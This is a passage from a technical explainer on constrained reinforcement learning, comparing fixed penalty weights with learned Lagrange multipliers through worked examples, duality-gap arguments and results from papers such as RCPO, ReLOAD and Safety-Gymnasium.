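The distance shrinks only if this number is between −1 and 1, so the step size has to be below $2/(2+K)$.

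| Penalty factor $K$ | Settles at | Violation | Step size must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 18 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 198 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The remaining violation is $4/(2+K)$, always twice the largest stable step size. Making the violation ten times smaller therefore requires steps ten times smaller, which slows training accordingly.

Suppose the designer keeps a step size of 0.05 and starts from $x = 3$, the best point without a limit. With $K = 2$, the agent moves smoothly towards $x = 2$. With $K = 18$, it happens to land on 1.2 in a single step. With $K = 198$, the first step takes it to −16.8, far below the limit, where the penalty is zero and only the reward pulls it back. It needs 22 more steps to get above 1. The next step sends it back below the limit, and it keeps alternating between being over-conservative and violating the limit.

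*Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) reports both failures in a simulation of one car following another. The agent earns reward for driving fast and close behind the front car, whose speed varies at random. The constraint requires the gap to stay above 2 metres for the next 40 steps (four seconds) with a probability of at least 90% in one experiment and 99.9% in another. The penalty is the squared shortfall in that probability, multiplied by half the penalty factor.

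Peng and colleagues tried fixed penalty factors of 12 and 80, with five runs each. Neither met the required probability in either experiment, and the larger factor also made training oscillate. With a factor of 12, the agent earned more reward than with their proposed method, but only because it broke the constraint.

The policy falls short of the requirement because the effective weight on safety, which is the factor multiplied by the shortfall, shrinks as the policy gets closer. Suppose the requirement is to be safe 90% of the time. With a factor of 12, a policy that is safe 80% of the time has an effective weight of $12 \times 0.1 = 1.2$ on safety, but at 89% the weight is only 0.12. With a factor of 80, the weights are 8 and 0.8. Peng and colleagues compare this to a proportional controller, such as a heater whose power depends on how far the room is below its target temperature. The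 factor corresponds to the controller's gain. At low gain the room settles below the target, and at high gain the system can oscillate.

Only two factors were tested, and one between 12 and 80 might have done better, but it would still have left some shortfall for the same reason as in the running example. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) report a more favourable result in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*. They use a squared penalty to train agents that explore as widely as possible within a constraint, and report that in a small grid world their method was robust to the choice of penalty factor. They also prove that the final policy can come as close as desired to the optimum with as small a violation as desired. This guarantee is useful if the designer can tolerate a small violation, and it is consistent with the running example, where the violation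 is small but never zero.

### Why a heavy weight hurts

A high penalty weight can reduce performance by changing which policy is best, by making the updates too large, or by amplifying noise. All three problems can appear as low return in a training log, but they need different fixes.

Over-enforcement occurs when the penalty weight is so high that an over-conservative policy becomes the best one. Even a perfect optimiser with unlimited data would then end at that policy, so the only fix is to lower the weight.

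The problem with large updates comes from curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. With an ordinary weight on cost, the running example doesn't show this problem because its cost is just $x$, which has no curvature, so any step size below 1 works at any weight. In a neural network, the cost is a curved function of the parameters, and the weight multiplies that curvature. If the return has curvature $a$ in some direction and the cost has curvature $b$, the largest stable step size near the optimum is $2/(a + \lambda b)$, which shrinks as $\lambda$ grows. A smaller learning rate keeps the updates stable, and dividing the objective by $1+\lambda$ has much the same effect.

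The noise comes from estimating gradients with a limited number of episodes. Any error in the cost gradient is multiplied by $\lambda$ in the update. Quadrupling the weight quadruples this error, and averaging it back to its original size takes sixteen times as many episodes. *CSPO* lists this amplified variance, along with over-conservative behaviour, as a consequence of the large factors that penalty methods often need. Dividing the update by $1+\lambda$ doesn't solve the problem, because it shrinks the reward's contribution by the same proportion as the noise.

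A squared penalty adds a second source of noise, since the agent also has to estimate the violation. Peng and colleagues simulated 4,096 trajectories per update. If the true probability of staying safe is 90%, an estimate from that many has a standard error of about half a percentage point. A factor of 80 turns this into an error of nearly 0.4 in the effective weight, compared with 0.06 for a factor of 12. Wolf and colleagues point out that the gradient of such a penalty depends on both the size of the violation and its gradient. An algorithm ordinarily needs separate estimates of the two to avoid bias, which takes more data, but their own method needs only one batch of experience per update.

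A designer can often tell these problems apart by changing one setting at a time. If a smaller learning rate removes the oscillation, the steps were too large. If more episodes per update help, noise was probably the cause. If the policy stays well below the limit and neither change makes a difference, the weight is probably too high.

Very high penalty weights also cause problems for algorithms that learn a value function, a network that predicts future reward and penalty. Suppose ordinary rewards are around 1 and a violation subtracts 1,000. A 1% error in predicting the penalty is then as large as 10 ordinary rewards, and the agent can no longer identify the better of two safe actions. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) studies agents that should avoid violations altogether. In theory, the highest possible penalty is best for that goal, but the paper warns that too high a penalty may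 make training numerically unstable when the algorithm learns its value function.

The same paper describes two reasons why a weight that looks heavy may still be too light, one of which is delay. A car may be going too fast to stop before it hits anything. If the penalty applies only at the crash, discounting reduces its influence on the earlier decision to speed up. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a delay of 100 steps, the penalty counts for only 37% of its nominal size, so it has to be 2.7 times as heavy to have the same effect. The penalty needed grows exponentially with the longest such delay. Applying the penalty earlier, for example as soon as the car is going too fast, can reduce the problem.

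The other reason is the bonus for random actions in algorithms such as SAC. A large enough bonus outweighs any fixed penalty and makes the policy less safe. *Viability of Future Actions* concludes that the penalty has to grow with the bonus. A designer should therefore run the sweep with the same bonus as the final training run, or check the weight again after changing the bonus.

A fixed weight also applies in full from the first update, before the agent has learned to earn any reward. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with SAC agents that lose a fixed amount of reward whenever they leave the safe region. For a simulated quadrotor drone, the researchers started these agents from a policy that had already learned to follow a path without a penalty, partly to avoid poor exploration early on. If a heavy weight stops an agent from learning anything,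 a designer can try the same approach.

Those comparison agents used a weight of either 1 or 1,000, with ten seeds each. The gap between the two is wider than the entire range Spoor and colleagues covered with 25 weights. Results at these two weights can show what happens when the weight is very low or very high, but not how well a fixed weight performs after a proper sweep.

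## When no fixed weight gives the wanted policy

A bisection search works only if some weight brings the cost close to the limit. A heavier weight can't raise the cost of the best policy, but at a certain weight the cost may drop suddenly from well above the limit to far below it. Further runs would then locate that weight more precisely without producing a policy near the limit.

### A cost that jumps past the limit

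Ramirez and colleagues give an example with a single number $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. The task is to minimize $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. As $x$ grows, $\cos x$ falls and $\sin x$ rises, so the best choice is the largest $x$ that meets the limit, which is $\arcsin \varepsilon$. For a limit of 0.5, the best $x$ is $\pi/6$, or about 0.52, where $\cos x$ is 0.87.

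With a penalty weight $\lambda$, the task becomes minimising

$$\cos x + \lambda \sin x.$$

The graph of this function is an arch, so its lowest point is at one end of the interval. The function equals 1 at $x = 0$ and $\lambda$ at $x = \pi/2$. Any weight below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1 and exceeds any limit below 1. Any weight above 1 gives $x = 0$, the most cautious choice, where $\cos x$ is at its maximum. At a weight of exactly 1 the two ends tie, so no weight gives the wanted policy, $x = \arcsin \varepsilon$.

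Calculus does supply a candidate weight. The derivative at $x = \pi/6$ is zero when $\lambda = \tan(\pi/6)$, about 0.58. But at that weight the penalised objective is 1.15 at $x = \pi/6$, compared with 1 at $x = 0$ and 0.58 at $x = \pi/2$. The wanted answer is the worst point on the interval, and gradient descent that starts near it will move away. (A weight that training adjusts can reach the answer if the designer damps its updates, as a later section explains.)

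### The convex envelope

We can compare this with the earlier examples by treating $-\cos x$ as the return and $\sin x$ as the cost. The return-cost frontier is then a quarter circle that steepens as it rises from a return of −1 at cost 0 to a return of 0 at cost 1. In the running example, the frontier flattens as cost rises, so the agent settles where the slope equals the weight. On the quarter circle, an agent at that point gains by moving in either direction, because moving up adds more return than penalty and moving down removes more penalty than return.

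A weighted sum can reach only the points where a string pulled tight over the top of the frontier would touch it. If the vertical axis shows a quantity to minimise, as in the original problem, the string runs underneath the curve and traces its convex envelope. For the quarter circle, the string is a straight line between the two ends with a slope of 1, which is why the answer switches at a weight of 1. Wherever the frontier bends away from the string, the cost jumps across the gap. A designer can't easily check for this beforehand because, as Ramirez and colleagues point out, learning the shape of the curve near the limit means solving the constrained problem there.

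The sag also loosens the Lagrangian's upper bound on the best return within the limit. With a limit of 0.5, the lowest upper bound is −0.5, at a weight of 1, but the best return within the limit is −0.87. The difference, 0.37, is the duality gap.

### Why the gap is zero in reinforcement learning

Paternain and colleagues proved that the Lagrangian bound is exact in constrained reinforcement learning, so the duality gap is zero. The theorem places conditions on the rewards and costs. It also requires the maximisation to cover every possible policy, including policies that choose between actions at random with any probabilities, and this requirement removes the sag.

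The proof describes each policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Return is the sum of each action's reward multiplied by its frequency, and cost is calculated the same way. The proof then uses the known fact that, for any two policies in a Markov decision process, there is a third whose frequencies lie any chosen fraction of the way between theirs. Its return and cost lie at the same fraction. An agent can therefore reach every point on the straight line between two points of the frontier, so the frontier can't dip below that line.

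The cosine example has a gap because the agent must choose a single value of $x$. Suppose it may instead toss a fair coin between $x = 0$ and $x = \pi/2$. The average of $\sin x$ is then 0.5, which meets the limit, and the average of $\cos x$ is also 0.5, better than the 0.87 at $\arcsin 0.5$. This closes the gap, but half of the draws have a cost of 1, twice the limit.

Spoor and colleagues' measured frontier for Hopper flattens and then steepens again. The theorem rules out that shape for the true frontier if random mixtures are available, so some of the trained policies in the flat stretch presumably fall short of the best achievable return.

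### The right weight without the right policy

A zero duality gap means that the best penalty weight gives the correct value for the highest return the constraint allows. Training at that weight may still produce the wrong policy.

Consider an agent that makes one choice. Action A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, action B has neither, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5. If the agent picks A with probability $p$, its return and its cost are both $p$, so the best permitted policy is $p = 0.5$. The Lagrangian is

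$$p - \lambda(p - 0.5) = (1-\lambda)\,p + 0.5\lambda.$$

For any weight below 1, the Lagrangian is largest at $p = 1$, so the agent always picks A and its cost is twice the limit. For any weight above 1, the agent always picks B and gets zero return. At a weight of 1, the Lagrangian is 0.5 for every $p$. That matches the best permitted return, as the theorem requires, so 1 is the right weight. But maximizing the Lagrangian doesn't favor $p = 0.5$ over $p = 0.9$, which breaks the limit, or over $p = 0.1$, which gives up most of the permitted return.

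*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that the best constrained policies are always among those that maximise the Lagrangian at the right weight. If only one policy maximises it, training at that weight finds that policy, but if several do, picking out the right one can be as hard as solving the original problem.

Such ties are common. Training with a fixed weight means solving an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has an optimal policy that is deterministic (never chooses at random). Constrained problems can often be solved only by policies that sometimes choose at random. In those cases, a deterministic policy must tie with the random one at the right weight. Rawat's factory has such a tie between dirty and clean energy.

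In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' example, an agent moves between a base and two regions. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. If both regions have weights below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If one region's weight is above 1 and larger than the other's, the agent stays in that region permanently. If both weights are exactly 1, every policy scores the same. Yet the agent can solve the problem simply by choosing between the two permitted moves with equal probability at every step.

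In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) call the belief that training on a single reward with the right weights must solve the constrained problem the "scalarization fallacy". They note that the difficulty mostly disappears when the limit is close to the lowest or highest achievable cost, because one signal then dominates. They also found that the limits in one widely used set of control tasks had been deliberately set near these extremes, so good results on those tasks are weak evidence about intermediate limits.

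### What neural networks change

A neural network can bring the duality gap back. Paternain and colleagues' bound on the gap multiplies the network's approximation error by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. They also acknowledge that most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its spread. Such a network can't put half its probability on each of two distant actions. In the cosine problem, a network that outputs one value of $x$ can't randomize between values, so the full gap of 0.37 returns.

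In the problem with actions A and B, an ordinary network can represent $p = 0.5$. The difficulty there is the tie, which a more expressive network would not remove.

Uncertainty about the environment can also create a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the designer knows a transition probability only to within a range. The gap is positive in this example and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

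In practice, the bonus for random actions in algorithms such as SAC blurs the jump. Suppose the agent choosing between A and B receives a bonus of $\tau$ times its entropy, a measure of how random the choice is. The best policy is then unique at every weight:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\lambda - 1)/\tau}}.$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, weights of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 give $p = 0.73$, $0.5$ and $0.27$. Every limit between 0 and 1 now has its own weight, which a sweep can find, but the sweep has to be fine. With $\tau = 0.01$, $p$ falls from 0.73 to 0.27 between weights of 0.99 and 1.01.

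### Mixing policies

A designer who can accept a limit on average cost can mix policies that are unsuitable on their own. For a single limit, two policies are enough. Suppose a sweep finds policies with costs of 40 and 10 on either side of a jump, and the limit is 25. Choosing between them with a fair coin toss at the start of each episode gives an average cost of 25. If the two policies tie for the highest Lagrangian at the weight where the jump occurs, the mixture ties with them, because its Lagrangian is the average of theirs. The mixture also meets the limit exactly, so no policy within the limit has a higher return. The drawback is that half of the episodes run under a policy whose average cost is 40.

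Mixtures also appear in the standard guarantees for primal-dual methods, which alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier. Such a method may keep switching between actions A and B, so that the average over training is right even though the policy is wrong at almost any moment. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the usual proofs therefore cover a mixture that picks one of all the past policies at random. Using this mixture requires storing every past policy, which means ten billion numbers for a network with a million parameters and 10,000 updates. The mixture also meets the limit only on average, so the policy it picks may violate the limit badly.

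Averaging the networks' parameters would avoid storing every network, but it doesn't average their behaviour. Moskovitz and colleagues tested this on a problem with two states in which the reward equals the cost and the agent may collect the reward at most half of the time. The average over training converged to the right answer when the policy was a table of probabilities, but the average of a neural network's parameters did not.

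An average can also hide how poor the final policy is. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move forward while keeping its height below a threshold. Training looked stable when averaged over several seeds, but in a single run the agent alternated between walking normally, which broke the height limit, and lying on the ground.

### Giving the policy the multiplier as an input

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the switching part of the deployed system. During training, the algorithm samples many values of the multiplier instead of adjusting it by a rule, and trains one policy to behave as well as possible for each. The policy takes the multiplier as an input alongside the state. After deployment, the multiplier starts at zero, and the system raises it when recent cost is above the limit and lowers it when cost is below.

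In the example with actions A and B, suppose the agent faces the same choice repeatedly and the multiplier changes by 0.6 for each unit of violation. Choosing A exceeds the limit by 0.5, so it raises the multiplier by 0.3, and choosing B lowers it by the same amount. The multiplier therefore tracks how far total cost has exceeded the limit. The agent picks A when the multiplier is 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. At 1.2 it picks B, which returns the multiplier to 0.9, and the agent then alternates between A and B. The average cost approaches 0.5, although neither action has that cost.

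Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average meets the limit with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, some policy satisfies the constraints by some margin, and each measurement of cost is unbiased. The average return falls short of the best by at most an amount proportional to the multiplier step size. In one test, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four respective regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement.

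With this approach, the policy has to learn good behaviour for a range of multipliers, and each extra constraint adds another dimension to that range. The deployed system must also keep measuring the cost, which rules out costs that only a simulator can observe. The guarantee applies only to long runs. The agent in the example starts by choosing A four times, so a short deployment would exceed the limit. A designer who knew roughly where the switch lies could avoid most of that excess by starting the multiplier near 1.

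*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) has the policy observe a running record of the constraint signal instead of a multiplier. The reward changes by a bounded amount as the record changes, whereas an earlier method of this kind imposed an infinite penalty once the record showed a violation.

### Methods whose last policy converges

Designers usually want to deploy the policy from the end of training, called the last iterate. One way to make it converge is to break the tie with an entropy bonus. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) combines this bonus with a quadratic term that discourages large multipliers. The resulting problem has exactly one solution, and the paper proves that the policy and the multiplier both approach it.

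Lu and colleagues use the same two terms. Their algorithm first finds the multiplier, then holds it fixed while training the final policy. With the bonus, a fixed weight does give a suitable policy.

The bonus also makes the agent act randomly in states where the constraint gives it no reason to. A smaller bonus reduces this error but slows convergence. According to Lu and colleagues' comparison, the number of policy updates Ding and colleagues' guarantee requires grows roughly as the inverse sixth power of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many updates. For Lu and colleagues' own method, the power is 3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many. Their proof also doesn't assume, as several earlier ones do, that an episode may start in any state. These are worst-case guarantees, mostly for policies stored as tables, and training may go faster. Ding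 and colleagues' method also keeps the probability of every action above a small minimum, so the policy can never rule out an unsafe action.

An optimistic update, which moves along twice the current gradient minus the previous one, can also make the last policy converge. In the example with A and B, if $u = p - 0.5$ and $v = \lambda - 1$ are the distances from the solution, the Lagrangian becomes $0.5 - uv$. Ordinary gradient steps of size 0.1 on both variables circle the solution and, away from the boundaries, drift outwards by about 0.5% per step. Optimistic steps of the same size spiral inwards at about the same rate. Ding and colleagues prove that an optimistic method reduces the error by a constant factor per step for small tabular problems, but Lu and colleagues caution that the constants in this result may be unbounded.

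Moskovitz and colleagues based their method, ReLOAD, on optimistic updates for neural networks. They prove that making only the multiplier's update optimistic isn't enough in general, so the engineer also has to change the policy's learning algorithm. ReLOAD keeps a copy of the previous value network because the current and previous estimates have to come from the same batch of experience. On the height-limited walking task, the agent trained with ReLOAD learned to move forward on its knees.

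The ReLOAD paper also compares its method with agents trained at a fixed weight, set to the average of the final multipliers from ordinary primal-dual runs. ReLOAD scored higher on reward minus weighted violations on every task chosen because standard agents oscillate on it. This supports the argument against fixed weights, though an average of multipliers that never settled may not have been the best fixed weight.

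ReLOAD's convergence proof applies to the problem written in terms of occupancy measures, and Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such theory for policies trained as networks. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, prove a weaker result for their own optimistic method, which is designed for language models. When the policy is a network, the final policy ends up in a neighbourhood of the best policy whose size depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

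## Letting training set the weight

Optimistic and entropy-based methods refine a simpler loop that adjusts the multiplier while the policy trains. With this loop, the designer specifies the limit and trains once, instead of training at many weights and choosing the right one.

### The primal-dual loop

Training starts with a multiplier at or near zero and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the reward and cost of every step.
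2. Average the total cost over those episodes. This gives an estimate, $\hat J_C$, of the policy's expected cost.
3. Update the policy with PPO or another standard algorithm, using $r - \lambda c$ as the reward.
4. Update the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\bigr).$$

Here $\eta$ is the multiplier step size. Suppose the cost limit is 25, $\eta$ is 0.01 and the multiplier $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the average episode cost is 40, $\lambda$ rises to 0.65. If it is 15, $\lambda$ falls to 0.4. Taking the maximum with zero keeps $\lambda$ from becoming negative.

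The order of the last two steps varies. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to an open-source library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, describes the multiplier update as the last step, but its code outline lists that update before the policy update. Both orders use the same episodes, so the choice shifts the multiplier by at most one update.

Ramirez and colleagues point out that setting $\eta$ to zero turns the loop back into training at a fixed weight. They also measured the extra computing time in two of their classification experiments and found 5.2% and 1.6%, which is small next to the time even one more training run would take.

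In the running example, suppose the agent finds the best $x$ for the current multiplier before every multiplier update. The results below are for three step sizes, with the multiplier starting at $\lambda = 0$.

| Updates so far | $\eta = 1$ | $\eta = 3$ | $\eta = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\lambda = 0$, $x = 3$ | $\lambda = 0$, $x = 3$ | $\lambda = 0$, $x = 3$ |
| 1 | $\lambda = 2$, $x = 2$ | $\lambda = 6$, $x = 0$ | $\lambda = 8$, $x = -1$ |
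| 2 | $\lambda = 3$, $x = 1.5$ | $\lambda = 3$, $x = 1.5$ | $\lambda = 0$, $x = 3$ |
| 3 | $\lambda = 3.5$, $x = 1.25$ | $\lambda = 4.5$, $x = 0.75$ | $\lambda = 8$, $x = -1$ |

The best $x$ is $3 - \lambda/2$, so the violation is $2 - \lambda/2$, and each update multiplies the distance between $\lambda$ and the right weight of 4 by $1 - \eta/2$. A step size of 1 halves the distance every time. A step size of 3 also halves it, but $\lambda$ lands on the opposite side of 4 after each update. At a step size of 4 the distance never shrinks, and the agent switches forever between a cost of 3 and a cost of −1. These costs average 1, which is the limit, although each is 2 away from it.

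The step size must be below $2/s$, where $s$ is how much the best policy's cost falls when the weight rises by one unit. Here $s$ is one half, which gives the cutoff of 4. The cutoff is about 0.036 in Circle and about 0.2 in Push, based on the weights that Spoor and colleagues' sweep gave for limits of 25 and 10. These estimates assume that cost changes linearly with the weight between the two measured points and that the policy is fully trained at every update, so they are useful only for comparing the tasks.

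### Why the multiplier has to move slowly

In practice, an agent takes only a few gradient steps between multiplier updates, so the cost it measures comes from a policy that is still adapting to an earlier weight. If the multiplier moves quickly, it can keep rising long after it has reached the right value because the policy has not yet responded, which is one cause of oscillation.

The convergence proofs avoid this problem by updating the policy faster than the multiplier. *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005) analyses such an algorithm using the theory of processes that run at several speeds and the envelope theorem from mathematical economics.

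The envelope theorem explains why step 4 works. The maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies is an upper bound on the best permitted return, and the right multiplier $\lambda$ gives the lowest bound. A small change in $\lambda$ affects the bound directly, through the penalty term, and indirectly, by changing which policy maximizes the Lagrangian. The indirect effect is zero to first order, because a small change of policy makes almost no difference at a maximum. The slope of the bound is therefore minus the violation of the maximizing policy, so raising $\lambda$ in proportion to that violation is gradient descent on the bound.

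In the running example, the bound is $\lambda^2/4 - 2\lambda$. Its slope is $\lambda/2 - 2$, which is minus the violation. This result relies on the policy being the best one for the current $\lambda$. If the policy has not yet adjusted to the current $\lambda$, minus the measured violation may not equal the bound's slope.

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the condition precisely for policies with parameters, such as neural networks. If $\alpha_k$ is the policy's step size at update $k$ and $\eta_k$ is the multiplier's, they require

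$$\sum_k \alpha_k = \sum_k \eta_k = \infty, \qquad \sum_k \bigl(\alpha_k^2 + \eta_k^2\bigr) < \infty, \qquad \frac{\eta_k}{\alpha_k} \to 0.$$

The first condition lets the policy and the multiplier move as far as they need to. The second makes the steps shrink fast enough for the noise to average out. The third separates the two timescales. Eventually the multiplier is almost constant while the policy adapts, and the policy adapts fast enough that its cost is close to that of the best policy for the current weight. Step sizes of $k^{-0.6}$ for the policy and $1/k$ for the multiplier satisfy all three conditions. The ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's is about 0.16 after 100 updates and 0.025 after 10,000.

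Under these conditions, with bounded noise and stable parameters, Tessler and colleagues prove that the policy and multiplier converge with probability 1. However, the policy may be only locally optimal, and it is guaranteed to meet the limit only if every local minimum of the cost is within the limit. Otherwise, the agent can get stuck at a policy that exceeds the limit but that no small change makes safer. A constant multiplier step size violates the second condition because its squares add up to infinity.

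A slow multiplier has a price early in training. Each update adds $\eta$ times the violation, so a multiplier that starts at $\lambda_0$ and never falls back to zero can reach the right weight $\lambda^*$ only if the violations along the way add up to

$$\frac{\lambda^* - \lambda_0}{\eta},$$

where costs below the limit count as negative violations. In the running example, starting from zero, the total is 4 with a step size of 1 and 40 with a step size of 0.1. So the early violations are no accident. A multiplier that starts at zero has nothing else to grow from, and halving its step size doubles the total excess.

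On a physical robot, that is a good reason to start with a higher multiplier, or with a policy that already behaves safely.

### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

Tessler and colleagues' algorithm, RCPO, also handles constraints that aren't simple sums over an episode, such as a cap on the average torque a robot applies per step or on the probability that it crashes. A value network can't learn these quantities directly because it estimates discounted sums of per-step signals. RCPO instead uses the discounted sum of per-step costs to guide the policy's training, and updates the multiplier from direct measurements of the real constraint. The value network learns fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest.

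The proof holds only if every policy that locally minimises the discounted cost also satisfies the real constraint. This is plausible for a torque limit, since a robot that applies no torque minimises the discounted cost and stays within the limit.

In a grid world where a rover must reach a goal without hitting rocks, RCPO learned faster and varied less between runs than a version of the loop without the discounted guide. Tessler and colleagues then trained six simulated robots with PPO under a limit of 25% on average torque, comparing the learned multiplier with fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table gives average torque and return for three of the five settings.

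| Robot | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

The learned multiplier brought five of the six robots to within two points of the limit, although three of those ended slightly above it. In HalfCheetah it kept about half of the unpenalised return, whereas a weight of 0.1 stopped the robot from earning anything.

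The results were weaker on Ant and Walker2d. Ant ended almost ten points below the limit. Walker2d met the limit without any penalty, so its right weight was probably zero, yet the learned multiplier reduced its return by more than 80%. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that Walker2d is the exception to their finding that RCPO beats the fixed weights that satisfy the constraint.

The fixed weights were also a weak baseline. No weight was tested between 0.00001 and 0.1, a 10,000-fold gap, and HalfCheetah's torque falls from 40.8% to 13.9% somewhere within it. A sweep of the kind described earlier would have searched that gap. The experiment shows that the loop can find a usable weight without being given its order of magnitude, but not that it beats a well-chosen fixed weight.

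### The settings that remain

A designer who lets training set the penalty weight still chooses the multiplier's starting value, its step size, how often to update it, and possibly a cap.

**Starting value.** In the notes to their library of 16 algorithms, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (*Safety-Gymnasium*, 2023) say that a high starting weight makes early exploration safer but can stop the agent from learning the task, while a low one delays learning to be safe. They start at 0.001 for single agents and 0.00001 for teams. Ramirez and colleagues argue for starting at zero because they consider any other value a hand-picked weight, though they accept that training can correct it.

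According to Ji and colleagues, a large step size causes oscillation and a small one slows convergence. The OmniSafe guide warns that the agent may earn little reward if the weight's starting value or step size is large, and may violate the constraint if they are small. The guide also tells users to expect different settings for different tasks.

Ji and colleagues use a default step size of 0.035 for single agents, but it works differently from the step size in step 4 because they update the multiplier with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. As long as the violation stays positive and fairly steady, each update raises the multiplier by about 0.035, whether the violation is 2 or 200. Under the plain rule, a violation of 20 would raise it by 0.7. For teams of agents, they use plain gradient steps with a step size of 0.78. Copying a step size from one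 implementation to another without copying the optimiser can therefore greatly change how fast the multiplier moves.

These defaults also limit how high the multiplier can rise during a run. With one update per batch of 20,000 steps, the multiplier takes about 114 updates, or 2.3 million steps, to rise from 0.001 to 4. A run of 10 million steps, the length in OmniSafe's example, contains 500 updates, enough for the multiplier to reach about 17. If the task needs a weight of 50, the run will end with the constraint still violated, even though the loop is working correctly.

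The multiplier's learning rate of 0.035 is over a hundred times the policy's 0.0003, although the proofs assume the multiplier is slower. The two rates can't be compared directly, because one applies to a single number and the other to thousands of network parameters. Whether the multiplier is slower depends on how much the policy's behaviour can change between two multiplier updates, and Ji and colleagues' PPO agents make up to 40 passes over each batch.

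Tessler and colleagues keep the multiplier between 0 and a maximum so that the algorithm stays stable, though they allow an infinite maximum when every local minimum of the cost is within the limit. A finite cap prevents the penalty weight from growing indefinitely. But if the cap is below the right weight, the penalty is again too weak to enforce the limit. In the running example, a cap of 3 leaves the agent at a cost of 1.5 however long it trains.

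A multiplier can stay at its cap or grow without end for several reasons. Ramirez and colleagues note that endless growth often means the constraint can't be satisfied, as happened when Roy and colleagues required a game character never to touch the ground. If the cost is still falling, though, the multiplier may just not have reached its final value yet. If the cost has stopped falling but the multiplier keeps rising, either the limit is out of reach or the agent is stuck. Training a second agent to minimise cost and ignore reward helps to tell which. If that agent gets below the limit, the limit is feasible and the problem lies in the training. If it doesn't, the designer should probably reconsider the limit before changing any other setting.

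**Update frequency.** OmniSafe's guide describes updating the multiplier once per batch, after all the policy updates. Waiting longer gives the policy more time to adapt and improves the estimate of its cost, but allows fewer multiplier updates per run. The estimate from one batch can be poor. For example, if episodes last 1,000 steps, a batch of 20,000 steps contains only 20 episodes. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 40, their average has a standard error of about 9, so when the policy's average cost is near the limit, the multiplier mostly responds to noise.

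### Is a step size easier to choose than a weight?

The case for the loop depends on a step size being easier to tune than a penalty weight, as Ramirez and colleagues explicitly claim. Part of this claim follows from logic, because the weight determines which problem the agent solves, whereas the step size affects only how well and how fast the agent solves the problem set by the limit. In the running example, every step size between 0 and 4 eventually leads to the right weight, but only one fixed weight meets the limit exactly.

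They tested the claim on the classifier from the earlier example of over-enforcement, where none of the 20 fixed weights came within one percentage point of the 70% target. They then used the same 20 numbers as multiplier step sizes. Fifteen of these, ranging from 0.00215 to 100, hit the target, and in all fifteen runs the multiplier ended between 1.83 and 1.86.

The other five step sizes were too small, and one of them was zero. A designer can predict roughly where they start to fail. At first the probability is about 50%, so the shortfall is 0.2, and training lasts 10,000 updates. A step size of 0.0001 can therefore raise the multiplier by at most $0.0001 \times 0.2 \times 10{,}000 = 0.2$, and the multiplier did end at 0.20. To reach 1.83 under a constant shortfall, the step size would need to be about 0.0009. In the experiment 0.001 was still slightly too small, because the shortfall shrinks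 as the multiplier rises. For other tasks, a designer with a rough idea of the weight needed can use the same arithmetic to find a lower limit on the step size before any training.

Ramirez and colleagues point out that the same coarse grid contained fifteen good step sizes and no good weight, though a finer sweep might have found one. The comparison seems fair, since a designer who doesn't know where the good values lie has to use a coarse grid.

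A bigger reservation is the task, which is to train a linear classifier on 400 data points in two dimensions. Every update uses all of the data, so the violation is exact. In reinforcement learning it is a noisy average over a few episodes, and each policy update changes the data. A step size of 100 worked for the classifier, although the first update must have raised the multiplier to about ten times the right value. I would not expect most reinforcement-learning agents to recover from that so easily.

 

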